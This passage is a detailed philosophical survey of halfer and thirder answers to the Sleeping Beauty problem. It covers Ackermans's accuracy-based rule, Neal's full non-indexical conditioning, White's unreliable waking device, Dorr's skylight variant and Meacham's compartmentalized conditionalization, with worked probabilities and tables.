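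A more extreme case makes the problem worse. Suppose that tails leads to a million wakings on successive days, with the researchers erasing her memories after each one, while heads leads to just one waking. From the third day on, Beauty learns immediately what day it is. On the first two days she can't tell, so her evidence then is the same as in the original puzzle. But each tails waking now has a weight of only one two-millionth, and

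P(heads) = (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 2/2,000,000) ≈ 0.999998.

The rule makes her almost certain of heads because of wakings that she knows she is not having.

### A revised rule

Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over moments that Beauty can't tell apart. She can tell Wednesday from Monday and Tuesday, so Wednesday gets its own term and takes no weight from H1, T1 or T2. The same goes for the 999,998 later wakings. In every version, H1 keeps weight 1/2 and T1 and T2 keep 1/4 each, so the answer is 1/2.

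| When the researchers erase memories | Heads, Schwarz's rule | Heads, revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday night, only after tails (Schwarz) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Monday night, after heads or tails (Lewis) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| After every waking (Elga) | 3/7 | 1/2 |
| After every tails waking, with a million of them | 0.999998 | 1/2 |

The revised rule also restores the difference between the original case and Dorr's. During the first minute in Dorr's case, Beauty can't tell her four possible situations apart, so each has weight 1/4 and she ends up at 1/3. The same happens if she has lucid dreams on both mornings and the researchers erase Monday's memories either way. Ackermans writes that the revised rule gives 1/2 with dreams, but this appears to be a slip for 1/3, since the dreaming credences are 1/4 each and Ackermans then says that the rule makes Beauty a thirder if she dreams and not otherwise.

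Ackermans considers this the best defence of Lewisian halfing but doesn't think it works. If Beauty cares on Sunday about how accurate she will be, she should also care about the accuracy of her beliefs later on Monday, after the researchers have told her what day it is. The revised rule requires her to conditionalize then, so her waking credences determine her later ones. If she wakes with the halfer's credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, her credence in heads will rise to 2/3. On Sunday she should expect that to be less accurate than 1/2, because heads and tails are equally likely and she will learn that it is Monday either way.

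Ackermans weights the two stages equally and looks for the waking credences with the lowest expected Brier score overall. These are about 0.424 for H1, 0.333 for T1 and 0.244 for T2, so Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be about 0.42. On this measure, Ackermans's credences score about 1.145, the thirder's 1.167 and the halfer's 1.181, so the thirder does slightly better than the halfer. Counting a later moment on Tuesday as well changes nothing, because if nobody has told Beauty that it is Monday, she can work out that it is Tuesday and that the coin landed tails, and her inaccuracy is then zero.

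A halfer can reply that only the immediate results of an update should count. Schwarz is inclined to think that the whole future course of a person's beliefs matters, but he worries that this might require you to become confident that the moon is made of cheese if you would otherwise lose all your geographical knowledge tonight. Looking ahead also makes Beauty's credence on waking depend on whether anyone will later tell her the day, which is about as odd as making it depend on Wednesday's memories. So 0.42 is not a very credible answer to the puzzle, but a halfer who appeals to accuracy still has to explain why accuracy an hour later doesn't count.

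### Must equal evidence mean equal credence?

Even if no accuracy rule works, Schwarz could be right that credence need not match present evidence. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) argues for this without using Sleeping Beauty. Suppose you spend the week building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on. It has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. On a common view of evidence, your evidence is now neutral about whether you are the person or the brain. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the person, because you knew all along that the duplicate would exist and never took this as a reason to doubt who you were.

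If you did become unsure, you could predictably lose money. In a variant where you duplicate your whole body and surroundings, you might pay $0.90 on Monday for a bet that pays $1 if you ever went to school. By Saturday you would no longer be sure that you had a childhood, and you would sell the bet back for $0.60. You could also make yourself less worried about a suspicious lump by having someone make a hundred copies of you, all with harmless lumps instead.

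Betting arguments don't clearly favour either side in Beauty's own case. Schwarz concedes that a bookmaker can exploit halfers, but thirders can lose too. On Sunday a thirder would accept a bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. On Monday, with credence 1/3 in heads, she would accept one that loses $9 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Together, the bets lose her $1 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Offering the second bet only on Monday would reveal the day, so Schwarz gives a version in which the researchers offer it at every waking and it takes effect only if she always accepts.

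Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss hold that what a person should believe depends only on her present state of mind. Hedden argues that being rational means believing what is sensible from one's own perspective, which doesn't include one's past states. Schwarz replies that norms of updating govern how a mind changes over time, so they don't require anyone to look up her old credences and decide what to do with them. The brain-in-a-vat case makes this reply plausible, but a thirder could accept it and still doubt that Beauty's history matters in the particular way that averaging requires.

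Rejecting norms of updating doesn't necessarily lead to 1/3 either. In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes accepts Hedden's view and argues from it that someone who cares only about the accuracy of her present beliefs, and doesn't know which waking she is having, should average over the wakings it might be. Builes concludes that Beauty should be a double halfer. But the general rule Builes defends would also keep heads at 1/2 after the minute in Dorr's case, so it conflicts with Dorr's calculation as well as with the step back to the original. For anyone who accepts that calculation, if people with the same relevant evidence must have the same credences, Beauty should answer 1/3 in the original case too. If their histories can make a difference, 1/2 remains possible, but the halfer still needs a rule for updating Sunday's beliefs that avoids Ackermans's objections.

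## What follows if Beauty uses only non-indexical evidence

A halfer might prefer a simpler rule than these, on which Beauty sets aside what day it is when she wakes and conditionalizes her Sunday credences on what she has learned about the world. But every waking has details she couldn't have predicted, and these favour tails, so the rule lowers her credence in heads below 1/2. Her credence would stay at 1/2 if she learned only that she had woken at least once, since she already knew on Sunday that she would.

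### Neal's rule

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, defends such a rule, *full non-indexical conditioning* (FNC). Under FNC, Beauty should conditionalize on all her memories and experiences, however trivial, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories and experiences exists". She should not add that she is that person, or that the experiences are happening now.

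Neal gives an example that shows why the trivial details matter. Researchers have recruited you and possibly others for an experiment, and you think every number of subjects from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Alone in a room, you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you conditionalize only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, you will consider 20 subjects about seven times as likely as one. Neal thinks the ratio should be 20 to 1, because an experiment with 20 subjects was 20 times as likely to include you. You can reach that ratio without using the word "you" if you also conditionalize on everything else you know about the subject who got the sequence, such as their age, their school and their opinion of rice pudding. Hardly anyone fits the full description, so the chance that some subject fits it is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects.

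Beauty's wakings are like the subjects. A fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and slight differences in her heart rate and blood sugar will affect her thoughts. Whatever exact experiences she is having, they had two chances to occur if the coin landed tails and only one if it landed heads.

Suppose there are n equally likely patterns of experience, and the pattern on one day is independent of the pattern on the other. After heads, the chance that a waking with her present pattern occurs is 1/n. After tails, it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)², which equals (2n − 1)/n². In the original case, her credence in heads on waking is therefore

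(1/n) ÷ [1/n + (2n − 1)/n²] = n/(3n − 1).

Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 if there is only one possible pattern and close to 1/3 if there are many. It stays slightly above 1/3 because the two tails wakings might have the same pattern.

### FNC in Dorr's case

Neal's discussion of Sleeping Beauty does not mention Dorr's case, so the following calculation is a reconstruction. When Beauty wakes in Dorr's case, she knows that a waking with her present pattern occurs. She wakes twice however the coin lands, so the chance of such a waking is (2n − 1)/n² for both heads and tails, and her credence in heads is 1/2. A minute later, she knows that a waking occurs with her present pattern and no returning memories. If the coin landed heads, only the Monday waking can fit that description, so the chance is 1/n. If it landed tails, either waking can fit it, so the chance is still (2n − 1)/n². These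 chances match those in the original case, so her credence in heads is again n/(3n − 1).

| Number of patterns, n | Dorr's case, on waking | Dorr's case, a minute later | Original case, on waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 10/29 ≈ 0.345 | 10/29 ≈ 0.345 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 100/299 ≈ 0.334 | 100/299 ≈ 0.334 |

The agreement doesn't depend on the patterns being independent. Van Horn (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, gives a more general formula for the original case. The probability of heads is 1/(3 − q), where q is the chance, given tails, that the other waking has the same pattern as this one. This is 1/2 if the wakings must match and exactly 1/3 if they can't. They can't match if, for example, the researchers draw a marble from an urn with one white and one black marble, put it by her bed on Monday, and use the other marble if they wake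 her on Tuesday. The same reasoning gives the same formula in Dorr's case once the minute is over.

FNC therefore supports Dorr's step from his case to the original. It uses only Beauty's Sunday credences and her present evidence, so it doesn't matter that she spent a minute treating H2 as possible. In both cases, heads leads to one waking without returning memories and tails leads to two. But FNC doesn't guarantee that the answer is 1/3. If the wakings are identical, the answer is 1/2 in both cases, so a halfer could accept Dorr's step but reject his calculation.

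If Beauty used only non-indexical evidence, her credence in heads would be 1/2 on waking, would rise to 1 if her memories returned, and would stay at 1/2 if they didn't. This would be odd, because her credence could go up but never down. Bradley himself says that if a flood of memories would make heads more likely, its absence must make heads less likely.

The calculation is also a problem for the contrast Bradley draws between the cases. Bradley says that in the original case, "unlike in the variant case", Beauty has no non-indexical information to conditionalize on. But a waking without returning memories happens on Monday however the coin lands, so the fact that one occurs is no evidence about the toss. Her credence falls in Dorr's calculation because no memories have returned *today*, which is self-locating evidence. Bradley could allow her to use it, but he would then need another reason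 to stop her from using "the researchers have woken me today" in the original case. If he allows only non-indexical evidence, the two cases get the same answer.

### The Prince

Neal also argues for 1/3 by giving Beauty a companion. The researchers put a Prince to sleep in the same room and wake him on both days, erasing his memory of Monday before he wakes on Tuesday. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake, his credence in heads should fall to 1/3, because the chance of finding her awake was 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails. He is in nearly the same position as Beauty in Dorr's case. Like her, he considers all four possibilities and then rules out H2, but he does so because he sees that Beauty is awake, whereas she does so because no memories of Monday return.

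The Prince can tell Beauty his conclusion. She has the same information as he does and agrees that his reasoning is right for him, so Neal sees no grounds for her to reach a different answer for herself. The Prince doesn't need to tell her, since she can work it out, and he could just as well be behind a curtain. Neal then asks whether removing the Prince altogether would matter.

This argument plays the same role as Dorr's transfer step, but it compares two people instead of two stories. A halfer can repeat Bradley's point that the Prince might have found Beauty asleep, while Beauty could never have found herself asleep. But the halfer then has to say that two rational people who have shared all their information can still disagree about how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

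The Prince's reasoning, as Neal states it, doesn't apply FNC. The Prince sees Beauty awake on Monday however the coin lands, so the fact that he sees her awake at some point is no evidence about the toss. The chance of 1/2 that he uses is the chance that she is awake *today*. If his wakings were otherwise identical, he too would stay at 1/2 under FNC. Neal would presumably answer that they can't be identical. He thinks a perfect match between two wakings is arguably impossible in principle, and that people who picture one have made the puzzle harder than it is.

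For this reason Neal offers a puzzle without memory loss. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one woman or with each of two women, who live in different port cities. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook that he hasn't read. You are his child, and you know all this, but not the order of the cities or whether you have a half-sibling. The chance that he would have a child with your mother was 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. If you then learn that your city comes first, your credence should rise to 1/2, just as thirders think Beauty's should when she learns that it is Monday.

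In the sailor's child problem, 1/3 is hard to dispute, but a halfer can accept it and still answer 1/2 for Beauty, because your mother might not have had a child with the sailor, whereas Beauty was certain to wake. Van Horn, in a comment on the same post, points out that the sailor's child problem corresponds to a special version of Beauty's puzzle. In that version, her two wakings after tails have to differ, and after heads a second toss chooses the day of her single waking. So even if the two puzzles should be treated identically, that would not settle what Beauty should think if her wakings were the same.

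### White's unreliable waking device

White turned non-indexical evidence against thirders, including Dorr. In White's version, the researchers don't wake Beauty directly. Whenever they would have woken her in the original story, they switch on a device that wakes her with chance c. If c is less than 1, she might sleep through the whole experiment, so when she wakes she learns something that she didn't know on Sunday: that she is awake at least once. The chance of this was c given heads and 1 − (1 − c)² given tails. Conditionalizing on it gives

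P(heads) = c ÷ [c + 2c − c²] = 1/(3 − c).

This is 1/2 when the device always works and approaches 1/3 as c approaches 0. White finds this a pleasing result for halfers, who can say that the thirder's answer is right only in the limit, when Beauty was very unlikely to wake at all.

Dorr's reasoning gives heads a credence of 1/3 for every c. In a version of his case where the researchers switch on the device on both days however the coin lands, Beauty was equally likely to wake in each of the four possibilities, so each gets 1/4. Ruling out H2 then leaves heads at 1/3. White objects that this leaves out how strongly her waking supports tails. Suppose that c is 0.1 and that tails means 25 days with the device instead of two. Beauty then had a 93% chance of waking at least once if the coin landed tails, but only a 10% chance if it landed heads. White's method puts her credence in heads at about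 0.10, compared with 1/2 if the device always works. The thirder's method puts it at 1/26 in both cases.

Horgan accepts that thirders get the same answer for every c, but denies that this is a problem. His calculation for the original case still applies, because Beauty conditionalizes on being woken *today* and not just on being woken at least once. With his preliminary 1/4s, the probability of each possibility together with her waking today is c/4 for H1, T1 and T2, and 0 for H2. Dividing by the total, 3c/4, cancels c and gives 1/3 for each of H1, T1 and T2. Horgan thinks White's challenge succeeds against thirders like Elga, who say that Beauty learns nothing relevant when she wakes. Horgan's reply relies on the preliminary 1/4s that Pust rejects, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who sides with Pust.

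### Dorr's skylight

Dorr wrote *A challenge for halfers* in reply to White. In his version, Beauty sleeps in a room with a skylight. Each day's weather has n equally likely states and is independent of the other day's weather and of the coin toss. Her wakings are otherwise identical. If she wakes and sees rain, for example, she learns that she wakes at least once in the rain. If she follows White's method, her credence in heads should then be n/(3n − 1).

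This is FNC's formula, with the weather as the pattern of experience. It is also White's formula with c = 1/n, because Beauty has a 1/n chance of seeing rain at each waking, just as each use of White's device has a chance c of waking her. Dorr concludes, awkwardly for White, that a halfer who reasons in this way should give an answer very near 1/3, because any realistic waking has so many unpredictable details. The halfer should still answer 1/2 only in the far-fetched case where Beauty is certain that her wakings will be exactly alike.

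Dorr does not treat this as another argument for 1/3, because he thinks it "obviously incorrect" that details like the weather could matter. He says they don't matter because evidence is partly self-locating. As n grows, what Beauty learns about the world favours tails more strongly, and her self-locating evidence favours tails less strongly by exactly enough to compensate. He says the same happens with White's device as c falls.

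We can quantify this, though Dorr does not. A thirder's odds of tails to heads on waking are always 2 to 1. The non-indexical evidence multiplies the odds by (2n − 1)/n, so the self-locating evidence must multiply them by 2n/(2n − 1). This second factor is the average number of rainy wakings after tails, given that there is at least one.

| Weather states, n | Non-indexical factor | Self-locating factor | Odds of tails to heads |
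|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 10 | 19/10 | 20/19 | 2 |
| 100 | 199/100 | 200/199 | 2 |

A supporter of FNC uses only the first factor. When there are many patterns, that factor accounts for nearly all of the result, so FNC gives almost the same answer as Dorr in realistic cases. Their answers differ most when there is only one pattern.

To show what is wrong with relying on the first factor alone, Dorr changes the story so that Beauty wakes in exactly the same state of sensory deprivation each time and opens her eyes shortly afterwards. On that approach, if the weather can only be sunny or rainy, her credence in heads should be 1/2 before she looks and 2/5 afterwards, whichever she sees. Since she knows in advance that looking will lower her credence, Dorr finds it absurd for her to keep it at 1/2 until she looks. There is "no need to bother looking" if the result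 will be the same either way.

A reader of Van Horn's post raised the same objection, and Van Horn replied that the usual ban on predictable changes in credence applies only if the things one might learn exclude one another. "I wake at least once in the sun" and "I wake at least once in the rain" can both be true after tails. Each has probability 5/8, so their probabilities add up to 5/4. Weighting the two possible credences in heads by these probabilities gives 5/8 × 2/5 + 5/8 × 2/5 = 1/2, the initial probability of heads.

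The arithmetic is right, but the result is still odd, because Beauty is about to see either sun or rain, and "it is sunny now" and "it is rainy now" exclude one another. Van Horn answers that sentences with "now" or "today" aren't legitimate propositions, because their truth changes over time. That is hard to accept. As another commenter pointed out, if the researchers give Beauty a cookie on Monday and ice cream on Tuesday, she would seem to have no legitimate belief about whether she will get a cookie in five minutes.

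A halfer could reply that the thirder's Beauty also changes her credence in heads predictably, from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday. But she loses track of the day in between, and nothing like that happens when she opens her eyes. She also can't predict the fall in her credence while she waits in Dorr's own case, since her memories might still return.

The blog post *Anthropics* raises the same objection to FNC, using an example in which people may have many copies, each of whom sees a random string of bits. It adds that as the copies forget the bits, their credences drift back to where they started. Beauty could likewise bring her credence in heads back to 1/2 by forgetting the weather. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* holds that every theory of anthropic probability, not just FNC, has some paradox.

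### Meacham's defence of the change

Some philosophers accept the result that Dorr calls absurd. Meacham (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs*, proposes a rule called *compartmentalized conditionalization*. Under this rule, a person should first divide her credence among possible worlds, ruling out a world only if her present evidence occurs nowhere in it. She should then divide each world's share among the places in it where she might be. If Beauty's wakings are identical, the rule keeps her credence in heads at 1/2, even after she learns that it is Monday, which makes Meacham a double halfer.

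Meacham illustrates the rule with a person who might occupy any of four positions, two in each of two worlds, and who has a credence of 1/4 in each position. The person then rules out one position in the first world. Ordinary conditionalization lowers the person's credence in that world to 1/3, whereas Meacham's rule keeps it at 1/2. Dorr's case has this structure, so when the wakings are identical, Meacham's rule conflicts with the calculation that Bradley and Schwarz both accept.

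If the wakings differ, the rule gives the same credence in heads as FNC. Meacham considers a version with coloured rooms. After tails, Beauty's room is black on Monday and white on Tuesday. After heads, a second toss decides which colour she sees at her only waking. Before she opens her eyes, her credence in heads is 1/2. If she sees a black room, she rules out half of the heads worlds and none of the tails worlds, so her credence falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees a white room.

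Meacham worries that this could lead to scepticism. Suppose you take seriously some strange worlds in which scientists are about to create a brain in a vat for every experience you might have in the next second. Whatever you experience, you can rule out many normal worlds but none of the strange ones, so you become more confident that you live in a strange one. Meacham replies that this happens only to people who start with a peculiar selection of worlds in mind. He thinks Elga's view faces a worse problem, because it makes anyone who gives even slight credence to a world that keeps producing duplicates of her eventually almost certain that she lives in it.

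This may be a good reason to prefer Meacham's rule to Elga's, but it doesn't answer Dorr's objection that Beauty can foresee the change before she looks. Meacham leaves arguments about foreseeable changes in belief for another occasion.

### Beauty alone, and Beauty in a very large universe

Dorr's own answer also depends on something outside the experiment, since he would answer 1/2 in the original case if Beauty were the only rational being in the universe. The first section's toy model, (N + 2)/(3N + 4) for N wakings by other people, is a reconstruction of his view, but Neal does a very similar calculation that includes the Prince. Without the Prince, the formula gives 3/7 for N = 1 and 6/17, or about 0.35, for N = 10.

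With only Beauty and the Prince in the universe, Neal's calculation gives a probability of 2/5 for heads. He distrusts this way of reasoning partly because the answer varies with the number of companions. Dorr accepts that it varies. If Beauty is alone, his view gives 1/3 after the minute in his variant, where both results of the toss lead to two wakings, but 1/2 in the original problem. His step from the variant to the original therefore fails on his own view when she is alone. FNC still gives the same answer in both cases, and that answer is near 1/3 if her wakings are varied enough.

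In a very large universe, Neal's and Dorr's positions are reversed. Dorr credits Nick Bostrom with the observation that if two theories both imply a universe so big that every possible state of evidence occurs somewhere, the fact that yours occurs can't help you choose between them. FNC would then make almost all scientific evidence useless for comparing such theories. It would also return Beauty to 1/2 in both the original case and Dorr's, since someone with exactly her experiences would exist however her coin landed. On Dorr's view, the many other people in such a universe bring the answer in the original case close to 1/3. Neal avoids FNC's results by applying it mainly to universes that are unlikely to contain two observers with exactly the same memories.
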